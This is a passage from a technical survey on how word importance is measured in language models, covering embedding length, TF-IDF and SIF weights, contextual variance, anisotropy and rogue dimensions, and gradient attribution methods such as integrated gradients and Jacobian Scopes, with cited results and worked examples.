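| Score | General term more frequent | General term less frequent | Average |
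|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency alone | 100.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% |
| Squared length | 94.1% | 24.9% | 59.5% |
| Corrected squared length | 75.9% | 61.8% | 68.8% |

Raw length behaves much like frequency here, and the correction removes much of that similarity. But the average gives both kinds of pair equal weight, even though general terms are usually the more frequent ones. When all 8,158 pairs count equally, raw squared length gets about 72% right, corrected squared length 70%, and frequency alone 67%. The correction makes length a purer measure of informativeness, but that doesn't necessarily make it a better predictor when frequency is itself a useful clue.

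### Finding keywords

Keywords are a more practical test because people chose them. Oyama and colleagues took 15 collections of English documents with keywords and ranked each document's words by their frequency multiplied by their information gain within that document. They couldn't use embedding length because a single document is too short to train embeddings on. So the experiment supports information gain as a measure of what people consider important in a text, but supports length only indirectly.

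A document scores 100 if a keyword comes first in the ranking, 50 if the best-placed keyword comes second, 33 if it comes third, and so on. These are the averages for six of the collections:

| Collection | Type of text | Random order | Count | Count × information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fao30 | articles | 4.9 | 15.9 | 36.9 |
| wiki20 | reports | 4.2 | 9.3 | 19.9 |
| Krapivin2009 | articles | 0.9 | 6.2 | 9.6 |
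| Inspec | abstracts | 10.5 | 16.3 | 14.6 |
| www | abstracts | 12.1 | 21.2 | 12.8 |
| kdd | abstracts | 10.1 | 18.3 | 10.1 |

Multiplying by information gain helped on ten of the 15 collections, mostly full articles, where a plain count ranks words like "the" near the top. The plain count did better on the other five, including all three collections of abstracts, and on kdd the score with information gain did no better than a random order. This is likely due to the sampling error described above, since most words in an abstract occur only once or twice, which makes their measured information gain mostly noise, and this experiment did not apply the shuffling correction.

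### Weights from word counts

A simpler way to favor informative words is to count them and give common ones less weight. The classic formula is TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency, which comes from search engines. Zubiaga (2020), in *TF-CR*, gives it as

$$f_{t,d}\times\log\frac{|D|}{n_t}$$

where $f_{t,d}$ is the number of times term $t$ occurs in document $d$, $|D|$ is the number of documents in the collection, and $n_t$ is the number of documents that contain the term. In a collection of 1,000 film reviews, "film" might occur in 800 and "hate" in 50. One occurrence of "film" would then have a weight of 0.22 and one of "hate" a weight of 3.0. In a general collection the order could easily be reversed. An embedding's length, by contrast, reflects the corpus that produced it and stays the same when somebody uses the embedding on film reviews.

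For averaging word embeddings, Arora, Liang and Ma (2017), in *A Simple but Tough-to-Beat Baseline for Sentence Embeddings*, proposed smooth inverse frequency, which multiplies each embedding by

$$\frac{a}{a+p(w)}$$

where $a$ is a small constant. With $a=0.001$, "the", which makes up about 5.9% of English text, gets a weight of 0.017, while a rare word like "isotropy" gets almost exactly 1. They also remove a direction that the sentence vectors have in common. The weighting improved results on textual similarity tasks, which compare a model's similarity scores with human ratings, by about 10% to 30%.

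These weights multiply the effect of length, because the embeddings in the average still have different lengths. For skip-gram vectors, length and weight both favor informative words, but if frequent words have longer vectors, the weight has to undo the effect of length first. Ethayarajh (2018), in *Unsupervised Random Walk Sentence Embeddings*, showed that length also distorts the theory that Arora and colleagues used to justify their formula. Under that theory, a sentence of two unrelated words can be as probable as a sentence that repeats one word, if the unrelated words have vectors 1.4 times as long. Ethayarajh replaced the dot product in the theory with the angle between vectors and arrived at nearly the same weight, $a/(p(w)+a/2)$, with a rule for calculating $a$. The new method did up to 44.4% better on textual similarity, but not all of that improvement comes from the weights, because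 the method also rescales the dimensions and removes five shared directions instead of one.

Adjusting the vectors can work better than weighting them. On one set of human similarity ratings, Yokoi and colleagues report a correlation of 0.46 for plain averages of GloVe vectors, 0.59 with smooth inverse frequency weighting and the shared direction removed, and 0.67 with their frequency-weighted whitening. Whitening changes both the directions of vectors and their lengths, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length either.

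Training can also produce such weights without a formula. In *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation*, Wada, Hirakawa and colleagues (2025) took static embeddings from a sentence encoder and trained them so that their averages reproduced the encoder's similarity judgments. Proper nouns had the longest vectors both before and after training, while articles, prepositions and numerals became much shorter relative to them. The rank correlation between a word's vector length and its rarity rose from 0.39 to 0.49. Since numerals shrank along with articles, the lengths had come to reflect what matters for sentence similarity, and a task about dates or prices would need different lengths.

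### The same weight for every task

Zubiaga's experiments show the effect of a weight that doesn't fit the task. He averaged word2vec embeddings with and without TF-IDF weights and trained a simple classifier, logistic regression, on 16 datasets. His own weight, TF-CR, uses the class labels to favor words that are frequent in one class and rare in the others. The figures are F1 scores averaged over the classes.

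| Dataset | No weights | TF-IDF | TF-CR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts by topic | 0.607 | 0.822 | 0.896 |
| Hotel reviews by star rating | 0.522 | 0.453 | 0.549 |
| Tweets by sentiment | 0.727 | 0.630 | 0.748 |

TF-IDF helped a lot with newsgroup topics, where a rare technical term often identifies the topic. It lowered the score on all the review and sentiment datasets, probably because people express opinions with common words like "good", "bad" and "not". It helped on only two of the 16 datasets, while TF-CR, which uses class labels, helped on all of them. However, two other weights that use class labels often did worse than no weights at all.

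Embedding length has the same limitation as TF-IDF, because its calculation doesn't take the task into account. It measures informativeness fairly well for common words in skip-gram embeddings, but a word can matter to a task without being informative in this sense. "Not" reverses the sentiment of "good" in "not good", yet its vector should be among the shortest because it can appear next to almost any word, which makes its neighbors close to a representative sample of the corpus.

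## What happens to embedding statistics when a word's vector depends on its context?

In a model with contextual embeddings, "not" has different vectors in "not good" and "not bad", and these vectors change from layer to layer. The "variance" of a word's embedding can therefore mean three things. Let $x_i^{\ell}$ be the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, where layer 0 denotes the input embeddings.

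The variance within a sentence is the same quantity as in the deviation score, with contextual embeddings in place of static ones:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert x_i^{\ell}-\bar x^{\ell}\rVert^2$$

where $\bar x^{\ell}$ is the average over the $N$ positions. Since contextual embeddings depend on word order, the deviation scores in "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" can now differ. In a two-word text, the two scores are still always equal.

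The variance across sentences describes a word type. If $x_{t,1},\dots,x_{t,n}$ are the vectors of $n$ occurrences of word $t$ in one layer, and $\mu_t$ is their average, it is

$$V(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\lVert x_{t,k}-\mu_t\rVert^2$$

The variance across layers follows a single occurrence through the model. It uses the cosine similarity of two vectors, which is their dot product divided by both lengths. This is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. With $c_i^{\ell}=\cos(x_i^{\ell-1},x_i^{\ell})$ and $\bar c_i$ as the average over all $L$ layers, it is

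$$\sigma_i^2=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(c_i^{\ell}-\bar c_i\right)^2$$

### One word across many sentences

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured how much a word's vector changes between sentences by averaging the cosine similarity over all pairs of its occurrences:

$$\text{SelfSim}(t)=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{j}\sum_{k\neq j}\cos(x_{t,j},x_{t,k})$$

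A self-similarity of 1 means context makes no difference to the vector's direction. If all the vectors have the same length $r$, self-similarity and variance can each be calculated from the other, because $V(t)=\frac{n-1}{n}r^2(1-\text{SelfSim}(t))$. For example, if "film" has the vectors (5, 0) and (3, 4) in two sentences, its self-similarity is 0.6 and its variance is 5. If "the" has (5, 0) and (−3, 4), its self-similarity is −0.6 and its variance is 20.

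Ethayarajh tested BERT, the language model GPT-2 and an older recurrent model called ELMo on sentences from a set of textual similarity tasks, using words that appeared in at least five contexts. He measured each word's self-similarity, which is the average similarity between its vectors in different contexts, and subtracted the average similarity between randomly chosen words, because any two vectors are similar in some layers. The adjusted self-similarity generally fell in higher layers and was close to zero in GPT-2's last layer.

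The words with the lowest self-similarity included "the", "of" and "to". These words have few meanings, so Ethayarajh concluded that the variety of a word's contexts causes its vectors to vary. High variance across sentences is therefore almost the opposite of informativeness. It doesn't show that a word matters to a task either, since "not" and "the" both occur in many kinds of sentences.

Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance*, connect this variance to vector length through a standard identity:

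$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k}\lVert x_{t,k}\rVert^2=\lVert\mu_t\rVert^2+V(t)$$

In the middle layers of BERT and of RoBERTa, a later version of BERT with different training, the average squared length of a word's vectors is nearly the same for every word. This is probably mainly because each layer ends with layer normalization, which rescales the vectors. The average squared length equals the squared length of the word's average vector plus the variance, so a word whose vectors vary more must have a shorter average vector. For example, the average squared length is 494.1 for "once" and 485.6 for "winked", but the variance is 254.2 for "once" and 81.1 for "winked", which occurs in fewer kinds of context. In the larger RoBERTa model, the squared length of the average vector predicted the variance almost perfectly ($R^2=0.999$). In GPT-2, which normalizes at a different point in the layer, $R^2$ was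 only about 0.5.

In these layers of BERT, a single contextual embedding is about as long for "the" as for a rare noun, so its length does little to distinguish frequent words from rare ones. Only the average of a word's embeddings over many sentences is noticeably shorter for frequent words, and that average describes the word type without the context of any particular sentence.

### Changes from layer to layer

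Wang and Kuo (2020), in *SBERT-WK*, used the variance across layers to weight words when combining them into a sentence vector. The weight of word $i$ is its share of the sentence's total:

$$\omega_i=\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_k\sigma_k^2}$$

This weighting measures how unevenly a word changes across layers, although they describe it as giving more weight to words that change faster. Suppose one word has a cosine similarity of 0.80 at each of 12 steps between layers. It changes a lot every time, but the variance of its similarities is 0. Another word has a similarity of 0.98 at eleven steps and 0.80 at one. It changes less overall, but its variance is 0.0025, so it would get all the weight in a sentence made up of these two words.

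The evidence that the weights favor informative words is mixed. Wang and Kuo sorted common words into three groups by variance. In SBERT, a version of BERT with further training on sentence pairs, the high group contained mostly nouns and verbs such as "guitar", "dog" and "jumping", and the low group contained many words like "can", "than" and "before". The split was much less clear in plain BERT, where "dog", "woman" and "cat" were in the low group and "before" was in the high one. Yet variance correlated more strongly with inverse document frequency, the rarity factor in TF-IDF, in BERT (rank correlation 0.32) than in SBERT (0.21), though both correlations are weak.

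Wang and Kuo also tested the weights on sentence similarity. On a scale where 100 is perfect correlation with human ratings, SBERT's average score rose from 70.65 to 71.20 when they applied the weights to last-layer vectors. It rose to 72.85 with vectors averaged over all layers, but the averaging may account for part of that gain. Heat maps showed more weight on informative words. Wang and Kuo didn't test how much the output changed when high-weight words were removed, so their results support using the weights to measure what matters to sentence similarity but don't show that the weights faithfully explain a particular output.

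### Narrow cones and dominant dimensions

All of these statistics depend on distances or angles between vectors, and in many models the geometry distorts both. One distortion is anisotropy, in which the vectors all point in roughly the same direction. In an anisotropic layer, two occurrences of "film" can have a cosine similarity of 0.95 and still be less alike than two random words.

The other distortion is that a few dimensions have much larger values than the rest. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, call these "rogue dimensions". They split cosine similarity into one term per dimension:

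$$\cos(u,v)=\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{u_jv_j}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

They then averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. The contextual models in the table have 768 dimensions, so an equal share for each dimension would be 0.13%. XLNet is another transformer language model.

| Model | Average cosine of random pairs | Share from the largest dimension |
|---|---|---|
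| word2vec (static) | 0.13 | 3% |
| GloVe (static) | 0.10 | 11% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% |

The deviation score uses squared distances instead of angles, but squared distances can have the same problem. In layer 9 of GPT-2, distances computed without the three most variable dimensions explained only 0.2% of the variance in the full distances. BERT was much less affected. In its first eight layers, distances computed without the three most variable dimensions still explained about 97% or more of the variance.

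The large values often occur at the first position or at full stops, so a deviation score can detect position or punctuation instead of importance. For example, we can add a third number to the invented embeddings for "I hate this film" from the static case, using 20 at the first position and 10 everywhere else. The deviation score of "I" rises from 0.26 to 56.51, and "hate" now scores 8.51. "I" therefore seems by far the most important word, even though the sentiment classifier might ignore the third number.

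Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether models rely on the rogue dimensions by setting single dimensions to zero in the last four layers and measuring how much the predicted word probabilities changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dimensions that dominated cosine similarity in the final layer made very little difference. The mismatch between a dimension's influence on cosine similarity and its effect on predictions was smaller in BERT, and *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) cites earlier work in which removing BERT's outlier dimensions hurt the model. Dimensions with large values can therefore matter to a model, but the size of those values is a poor guide to their effect.

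Rogue dimensions also affect the results on self-similarity. Timkey and van Schijndel repeated Ethayarajh's measurements without the five dimensions that contributed most to cosine similarity, and found that self-similarity stayed high in every layer of every model, including GPT-2's last layer, which had seemed to lose the identity of its words. The finding about common words seems more secure, at least for BERT, because Yamagiwa and Shimodaira found the same pattern with squared distances in a middle layer, where rogue dimensions have little influence.

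The rogue dimensions probably affect Wang and Kuo's weights as well. These dimensions tend to stay the same from one layer to the next, so they can keep the cosine similarity between adjacent layers high while the rest of the vector changes.

### Putting the dimensions on one scale

The simplest remedy is to standardize each dimension, using its mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ over a corpus:

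$$z_j=\frac{x_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

Alternatives to standardizing are to subtract only the mean, to subtract the mean and remove the directions along which the vectors vary most, or to replace the values in each vector with their ranks. Timkey and van Schijndel compared these methods by how well the resulting word similarities matched human ratings. Standardizing worked best overall, and after it the last layers did about as well as the middle ones. Subtracting the mean wasn't enough in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, because the rogue dimensions there also vary a lot between tokens.

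Standardizing limits an outlier's influence but doesn't remove it. Suppose inputs have 128 tokens and one of a model's 768 dimensions is constant except at the first position. Standardizing puts the value at that position about 11 standard deviations from the mean, however large it was. This adds 127 to the first token's squared distance from the average, compared with about 767 from the other dimensions combined. Leaving the first position out of the comparison would often be safer.

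Standardizing also gives every dimension the same variance, whether or not the classifier uses it. This makes sense for comparing word meanings in general, and the human ratings support it for that purpose. But a score for a word's importance to one output should give more weight to the dimensions that affect that output, and the corpus statistics don't show which ones those are.

Both distortions persist in newer models. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, examined 21 language models with up to 14 billion parameters. In Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B, randomly chosen vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.99. At the layer they examined most closely, two directions out of thousands accounted for 98% of the variance. OPT-6.7B also had an average similarity of 0.99, but it took 3,477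 directions to account for 98% of its variance. A narrow cone can therefore occur without a few dominant directions. Subtracting the mean wouldn't make the two directions in Qwen3-8B less dominant, because variance is already measured around the mean.

Holmström and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to recognize which of ten languages a token came from. In the layers of Qwen3-8B with two dominant directions, classifiers given only those directions did no better than chance, while those given only the remaining directions were right 96% to 99% of the time. A distance measure would largely miss this language information. The distortion doesn't seem to hurt the models, since the Qwen3 and SmolLM3 families were the best at applying what they learned from English training data to other languages.

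Anisotropy varies a lot between models. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compared six recent language models and found that GPT-OSS-120B was about 60 times as anisotropic as the next most anisotropic model. A threshold or ranking that works in one model may therefore fail in another.

### How specific the model's prediction is

Oyama and colleagues extended their theorem on the length of static embeddings to contextual ones. The extension concerns the last layer, where a language model turns the vector $u$ at a position into a probability for each word $w'$ in the vocabulary:

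$$p(w'\mid u)=\frac{e^{u\cdot v_{w'}+b_{w'}}}{\sum_{w}e^{u\cdot v_w+b_w}}$$

Here $v_{w'}$ and $b_{w'}$ are learned output weights. This is an exponential family of the same kind as in the static case, so the same derivation applies. The information gain at the position, $\mathrm{KL}(u)$, now compares the model's prediction with the overall word distribution, and the theorem becomes

$$2\,\mathrm{KL}(u)\approx\lVert G^{1/2}(u-\bar u)\rVert^2$$

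where $\bar u$ is the average vector over all positions in the training text and $G$ is the covariance matrix of the output weights.

Oyama and colleagues tested this on 2,000 sentences with BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Llama 2. They used the vector with the lowest information gain as the reference point instead of the average vector. The table gives the share of variance explained by a straight-line fit between information gain and squared length, before and after multiplying by $G^{1/2}$.

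| Model | $R^2$ before | $R^2$ after |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.183 | 0.003 |
| RoBERTa | 0.557 | 0.196 |
| GPT-2 | 0.054 | 0.431 |
| Llama 2 | 0.112 | 0.127 |

The static embeddings reached 0.831. The transformation the theorem requires made the fit worse for BERT and RoBERTa, and much better only for GPT-2. Oyama and colleagues still see an approximate linear relationship overall, and report uncentered correlations between 0.81 and 0.98. But uncentered correlation is high for almost any two positive quantities. For example, two unrelated quantities that each had a standard deviation of 30% of their mean would have an uncentered correlation of 0.92.

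Very confident predictions may explain part of the poor fit, since the approximation is again accurate only for predictions close to the overall distribution. Anyone with the model can calculate the information gain directly from its predictions, so there is little reason to estimate it from the vector's length.

Even an exact value would describe the prediction at a position, not the importance of the word there. GPT-2 and Llama 2 predict the next token. After "the United States of", such a model is nearly certain that "America" comes next. If "America" makes up one in 10,000 words, the information gain at "of" is about 9.2, whereas the static information gain of "of" is only 0.05. The high value comes from the whole phrase. In "I hate this film", many words could follow "I hate", so the information gain at "hate" may be low even if "hate" determines a sentiment classifier's output.

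BERT and RoBERTa predict the token at the position itself, and they can usually see that token. If the model is certain of a visible word $w$, the information gain is $-\log p(w)$, which measures how rare the word is.

### Several words in one vector

A score for the vector at "film" also needn't be a score for the word "film", because attention layers mix information from other positions into that vector. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, estimated how much each input word contributes to each vector in BERT. They took the derivative of the vector $x_j^{\ell}$ with respect to every input embedding and converted the sizes of these derivatives into shares:

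$$c_{i,j}^{\ell}=\frac{\lVert\partial x_j^{\ell}/\partial x_i^{0}\rVert}{\sum_k\lVert\partial x_j^{\ell}/\partial x_k^{0}\rVert}$$

The share $c_{j,j}^{\ell}$ is the contribution of a position's own word. They calculated it for 21,723 tokens in 408 examples from a paraphrase dataset.

| After layer | Median contribution of the position's own word | Positions where another word contributes more |
|---|---|---|
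| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

The examples averaged 58 tokens, so 10.7% is still about six times an equal share. Most of the rest came from nearby words, although distant words contributed more in the higher layers. These shares measure how sensitive the vector is to small changes in each input, which isn't quite the same as how much of each word the vector contains.

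The vectors nevertheless keep a clear trace of their own words. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map to turn each last-layer vector back into its input embedding, then picked the closest match among the words of the same sentence. They identified 93% of the tokens correctly, though finding the right word in the whole vocabulary would be harder. Recognizing "film" in a vector therefore doesn't mean that "film" accounts for most of what the vector contains.

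In "I hate this film", the vector at "film" may stand out in a high layer mainly because it contains information from "hate". A deviation score would then attribute the effect of "hate" to "film", and standardizing the dimensions wouldn't correct that. One way to attribute the effect correctly is to trace each word's contribution through the layers, including the attention weights. Another is to take the gradient of the output with respect to the input embeddings, where each vector still represents a single token.

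## What do gradients say about a word's importance?

A gradient with respect to a word's input embedding describes only the effect of very small changes to that embedding, so it doesn't directly measure the effect of removing the word. Researchers have tried several ways to derive a measure of importance from it.

### From slopes to scores

Let $x_i$ be the static embedding of word $i$, and let $g_i$ be the gradient of the output score $s$ with respect to it. If every embedding moves by a small amount $\delta_i$, the first-order Taylor expansion gives

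$$s(x+\delta)\approx s(x)+\sum_i g_i\cdot\delta_i$$

Li and colleagues used this expansion to treat a network as a linear model around one input, with the gradients as its weights. Gradient saliency is the size of $g_i$. If the embedding of word $i$ moves by at most $\varepsilon$, the score changes by at most about $\varepsilon\lVert g_i\rVert$, and it changes by that much when the embedding moves the full distance parallel to $g_i$.

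In the averaging model used earlier for "I hate this film", the gradient is $w/4=(-1.5,0)$ for every word. All four words therefore have a gradient saliency of 1.5, even though the whole output comes from "hate". The equal scores are correct because nudging any of the four embeddings by the same small amount would have the same effect on the output.

Removing a word is a much larger change, but the expansion still gives an estimate of its effect. Replacing $x_i$ with the zero vector means $\delta_i=-x_i$, so the estimated drop in the score is $g_i\cdot x_i$. This is gradient times input. It gives 3 for "hate" and 0 for the other words, which is exactly right because the model is linear. (It is right for replacement with zeros, that is. Deleting "I" altogether leaves an average over three words and raises the score from 3 to 4.)

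### The same word in different sentences

In a nonlinear network, the gradient at one word depends on all the other words. Li and colleagues compared a simple recurrent network, an LSTM (which has gates that control what it stores), and an LSTM that reads in both directions. On "I hate the movie", saliency was least concentrated on "hate" in the simple network, while the other words had almost no saliency in the two-directional LSTM. They suggest that the gates filter out irrelevant words. When they added "that I saw last night", words unrelated to sentiment had too much saliency in the simple network, but "hate" still stood out.

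The result was very different for "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". In the simple network, all the saliency fell on the second clause. Yet the network classified the sentence as very negative, and it confidently classified "though the plot is interesting" as positive when given that clause alone, so the first clause must have decided the output. In the LSTM, the first clause had most of the saliency, and in the bidirectional LSTM, both "hate the movie" and "plot is interesting" stood out.

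Li and colleagues concluded that first derivatives may be too rough an approximation for highly nonlinear networks. Saturation is one possible reason. The simple network passes its state through tanh, which flattens out as its output nears −1 or 1. At an input of 3, tanh has a value of 0.995 and a slope of only 0.01. A unit there can store that the review is negative, even though a small change to "hate" hardly affects it. A gradient near zero is therefore weak evidence that removing a word would have no effect.

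Saliency also depends on which output is explained. Li and colleagues trained another network to read a sentence and reproduce it word by word, and computed separate gradients for each word it produced. When the next word was "hate", the input words around "hate" had the most influence. By the time the network got to "boring", the words it had just produced, "plot" and "is", had more influence than "boring" in the input.

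### Averaging the gradient along a path

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate saturation with a function of one variable:

$$f(x)=1-\max(0,\,1-x)$$

The function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the output is 1 and the gradient is 0, so gradient times input is also 0, even though setting $x$ to 0 would reduce the output to 0.

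Their solution, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the real one:

$$\text{IG}_i=(x_i-x_i')\cdot\int_0^1 g_i\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

Between 0 and 2, the slope of $f$ is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full output.

This works in general. As $\alpha$ grows, the score changes at the rate $\sum_i (x_i-x_i')\cdot g_i$, so integrating that rate from 0 to 1 gives the total change. Integrated gradients divide this total among the words:

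$$\sum_i\text{IG}_i=s(x)-s(x')$$

Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. In practice, one approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line. They found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network.

Completeness fixes the sum of the scores, but individual scores can still differ from leave-one-out. Suppose "dreadful" and "boring" each add 1 to $x$ in the function above. Removing either word leaves the output at 1, so both leave-one-out scores are 0. Both gradients are also 0. Integrated gradients from zero give each word 0.5, which seems more sensible, since removing both words would reduce the output to 0.

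The second case, from Sundararajan and colleagues, is harder to judge. The function is $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with $x_1=1$ and $x_2=3$. Integrated gradients give $x_1$ all the credit because it is the smaller value along the whole path. Setting either variable to 0 would make the output 0, so leave-one-out gives 1 to both. Averaging each variable's contribution over the two orders of adding them gives each 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring their own answer to this average is somewhat subjective.

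### What should stand for a missing word?

Integrated gradients explain a difference from the baseline, so a poor baseline gives misleading scores. In the averaging model, suppose the baseline puts the vector (−1, 0) at every position. "Hate" then gets 1.5, and "I", "this" and "film" get −1.5 each. These correctly add up to −3, which is the real text's score of 3 minus the baseline's score of 6. But "I" seems to have made the review less negative, only because the baseline resembles an extremely negative review.

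Sundararajan and colleagues therefore recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and contains no signal. They use a black picture for images and zero vectors for text, although they acknowledge that zero vectors aren't a valid text input. They argue that zero is still a natural choice because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. That is plausible for embeddings trained on the task, but in some pretrained models the most frequent words have the longest vectors.

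The alternatives are the vectors of special tokens, such as the padding that fills short inputs or the mask that hides a word during BERT's pretraining. Although these are real tokens, the points between the vectors for the mask and "film" still don't correspond to any word, and the model never encountered them in training.

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, examined gradients along such a path in Llama 3.2, a one-billion-parameter language model. In their example, the plain gradient for the prediction "liberal" highlighted "Columbia". Integrated gradients from zero gave much more weight to the first few tokens and obscured "Columbia". Very close to the zero baseline, the gradients were concentrated on the earliest positions. Liu and colleagues attribute this to attention sinks, which are tokens, often the first one, that receive a lot of attention but add little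 content. The gradients near zero were also large, so the least realistic inputs had the most effect on the average. Further along the path, function words such as "and" often had the largest gradients.

### One number per word

*Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) lists three common ways to combine the entries of a word's gradient: the L2 norm, the sum, and the dot product with the embedding, which is gradient times input. The three can rank the same words in completely different orders, as in this invented example:

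| Word | Gradient | Embedding | L2 norm | Sum | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, −3) | (1, 1) | 4.24 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (1, 1) | (−2, −1) | 1.41 | 2 | −3 |
| C | (0.5, −1) | (2, −2) | 1.12 | −0.5 | 3 |

The norm is never negative, so it can't distinguish words that raised the score from words that lowered it. The sum can be negative, but its sign isn't useful because the sum is the slope for raising every number in the embedding by the same amount, and there is usually no reason to care about that change. The dot product's sign has a clear meaning, but large values in different dimensions can cancel out, as they do for A.

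This happens in real models too. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) ran a film review through BERT. The token "eastwood" scored highest by gradient norm and lowest by gradient times input, while integrated gradients put it in the middle.

To find out which scores to trust, Bastings and colleagues added training texts containing an artificial token that always indicated the label. The resulting classifiers were almost always right on new texts in which only this token revealed the label, while classifiers trained without it did no better than chance. The artificial token must therefore have determined the output, so a faithful score should rank it first. The table shows how often each score did so on film reviews. The LSTM had no mask token, so its last row uses the token for unknown words.

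| Score | BERT, short reviews | BERT, long reviews | LSTM, short reviews | LSTM, long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Gradient, mean over dimensions | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.29 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Integrated gradients from padding | 0.79 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
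| Integrated gradients from mask | 0.71 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The simplest score, the norm, worked best for BERT, and the baseline made a large difference there. But on a dataset of toxic comments, the norm ranked the planted token first in only 37% of texts for the LSTM, while gradient times input did so in all of them.

BERT's poor results with gradient times input probably come from layer normalization. Before its first layer, BERT normalizes each input vector by subtracting the mean of its entries and dividing by their standard deviation. Multiplying the vector by a positive number or adding the same amount to every entry therefore has practically no effect on the output. As a result, the gradient just before this step has a mean of zero and a dot product of zero with the input vector for every word, apart from rounding errors. Integrated gradients follows a path from the zero baseline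 that only multiplies the vectors, so it should rank words exactly as gradient times input does. The two methods had identical figures in all nine BERT experiments.

Bastings and colleagues also found that using probabilities $p$ in place of raw scores $s$ made a difference only for integrated gradients. The gradient of $p$ is $p(1-p)$ times the gradient of $s$. At a single input, that factor is the same for every word, so the ranking doesn't change. Along the path that integrated gradients uses, the factor varies, which gives some parts of the path more weight than others.

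### Gradients of a whole prediction

A language model gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary, so one must first choose a single quantity to differentiate. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu and colleagues compare three choices. Let $y$ be the model's final vector at the last position, from which it computes the raw scores (logits) $Wy$ for all possible next tokens. Let $J_t$ be the matrix of derivatives of $y$ with respect to the embedding of input token $t$. For any direction $v$, the influence of that token is

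$$\text{Influence}_t=\lVert v^\top J_t\rVert_2$$

This is the norm of the gradient of $v\cdot y$ with $v$ held fixed, and one backward pass gives it for every input token.

Semantic Scope uses the row of $W$ that belongs to a chosen next token, so it is ordinary gradient saliency for that token's logit. Temperature Scope uses the direction of $y$ and measures how strongly each input token affects the length of $y$. If $y$ gets longer without changing direction, all the logits grow in proportion and the prediction becomes more confident. For two candidates with logits of 1 and 0, tripling the length raises the first one's probability from 73% to 95%. The score leaves out changes in the direction of $y$, which also affect confidence.

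Fisher Scope covers the whole distribution. The natural measure of a change in the prediction is the KL divergence between the old and new distributions. As in the theory of vector length, its slope at the starting point is zero and the leading term is quadratic:

$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12\,(J_t\delta)^\top F\,(J_t\delta),\qquad F=W^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top\big)W$$

Here $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities and $\delta$ is a small change to the token's embedding. $F$, which takes the place of $G$ in that theory, is the covariance matrix of the rows of $W$, weighted by the current prediction. Fisher Scope uses only the direction in which a change to $y$ alters the prediction most. In the one-billion-parameter Llama model, this direction accounted for about 37% of the total, but using up to 256 directions improved the results only slightly.

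Liu and colleagues tested the scores by removal on six models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families, with one to four billion parameters. They used 1,000 passages from each of two datasets. LAMBADA consists of stories whose last word is hard to predict without the full context, and IWSLT2017 provides German passages with English translations. They replaced the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and combined the resulting drops in the log-probability of the correct last word. Larger values are better in these three of the 12 settings:

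| Score | Llama 1B, LAMBADA | Qwen 3B, LAMBADA | Gemma 4B, IWSLT2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.19 | 1.39 | 1.34 |
| Gradient times input | 1.28 | 1.39 | 1.17 |
| Semantic Scope | 1.30 | 1.34 | 1.06 |
| Temperature Scope | 1.32 | 1.55 | 0.99 |
| Fisher Scope | 1.32 | 1.41 | 1.20 |

In 10 of the 12 settings, the best Scope did significantly better than the stronger of the two earlier methods. One comparison was inconclusive, and integrated gradients did better on Gemma 4B with IWSLT2017. Choosing the best of three new scores gives the Scopes some advantage, but Fisher Scope alone had a better average than both earlier methods in 11 settings. Many of the differences are small, such as the gain of about 3% on Llama 1B with LAMBADA.

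The test measures the probability of the correct word, so it is surprising that Fisher and Temperature Scope did so well without using that word. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model's likely predictions depend on the same tokens that most affect the whole distribution.

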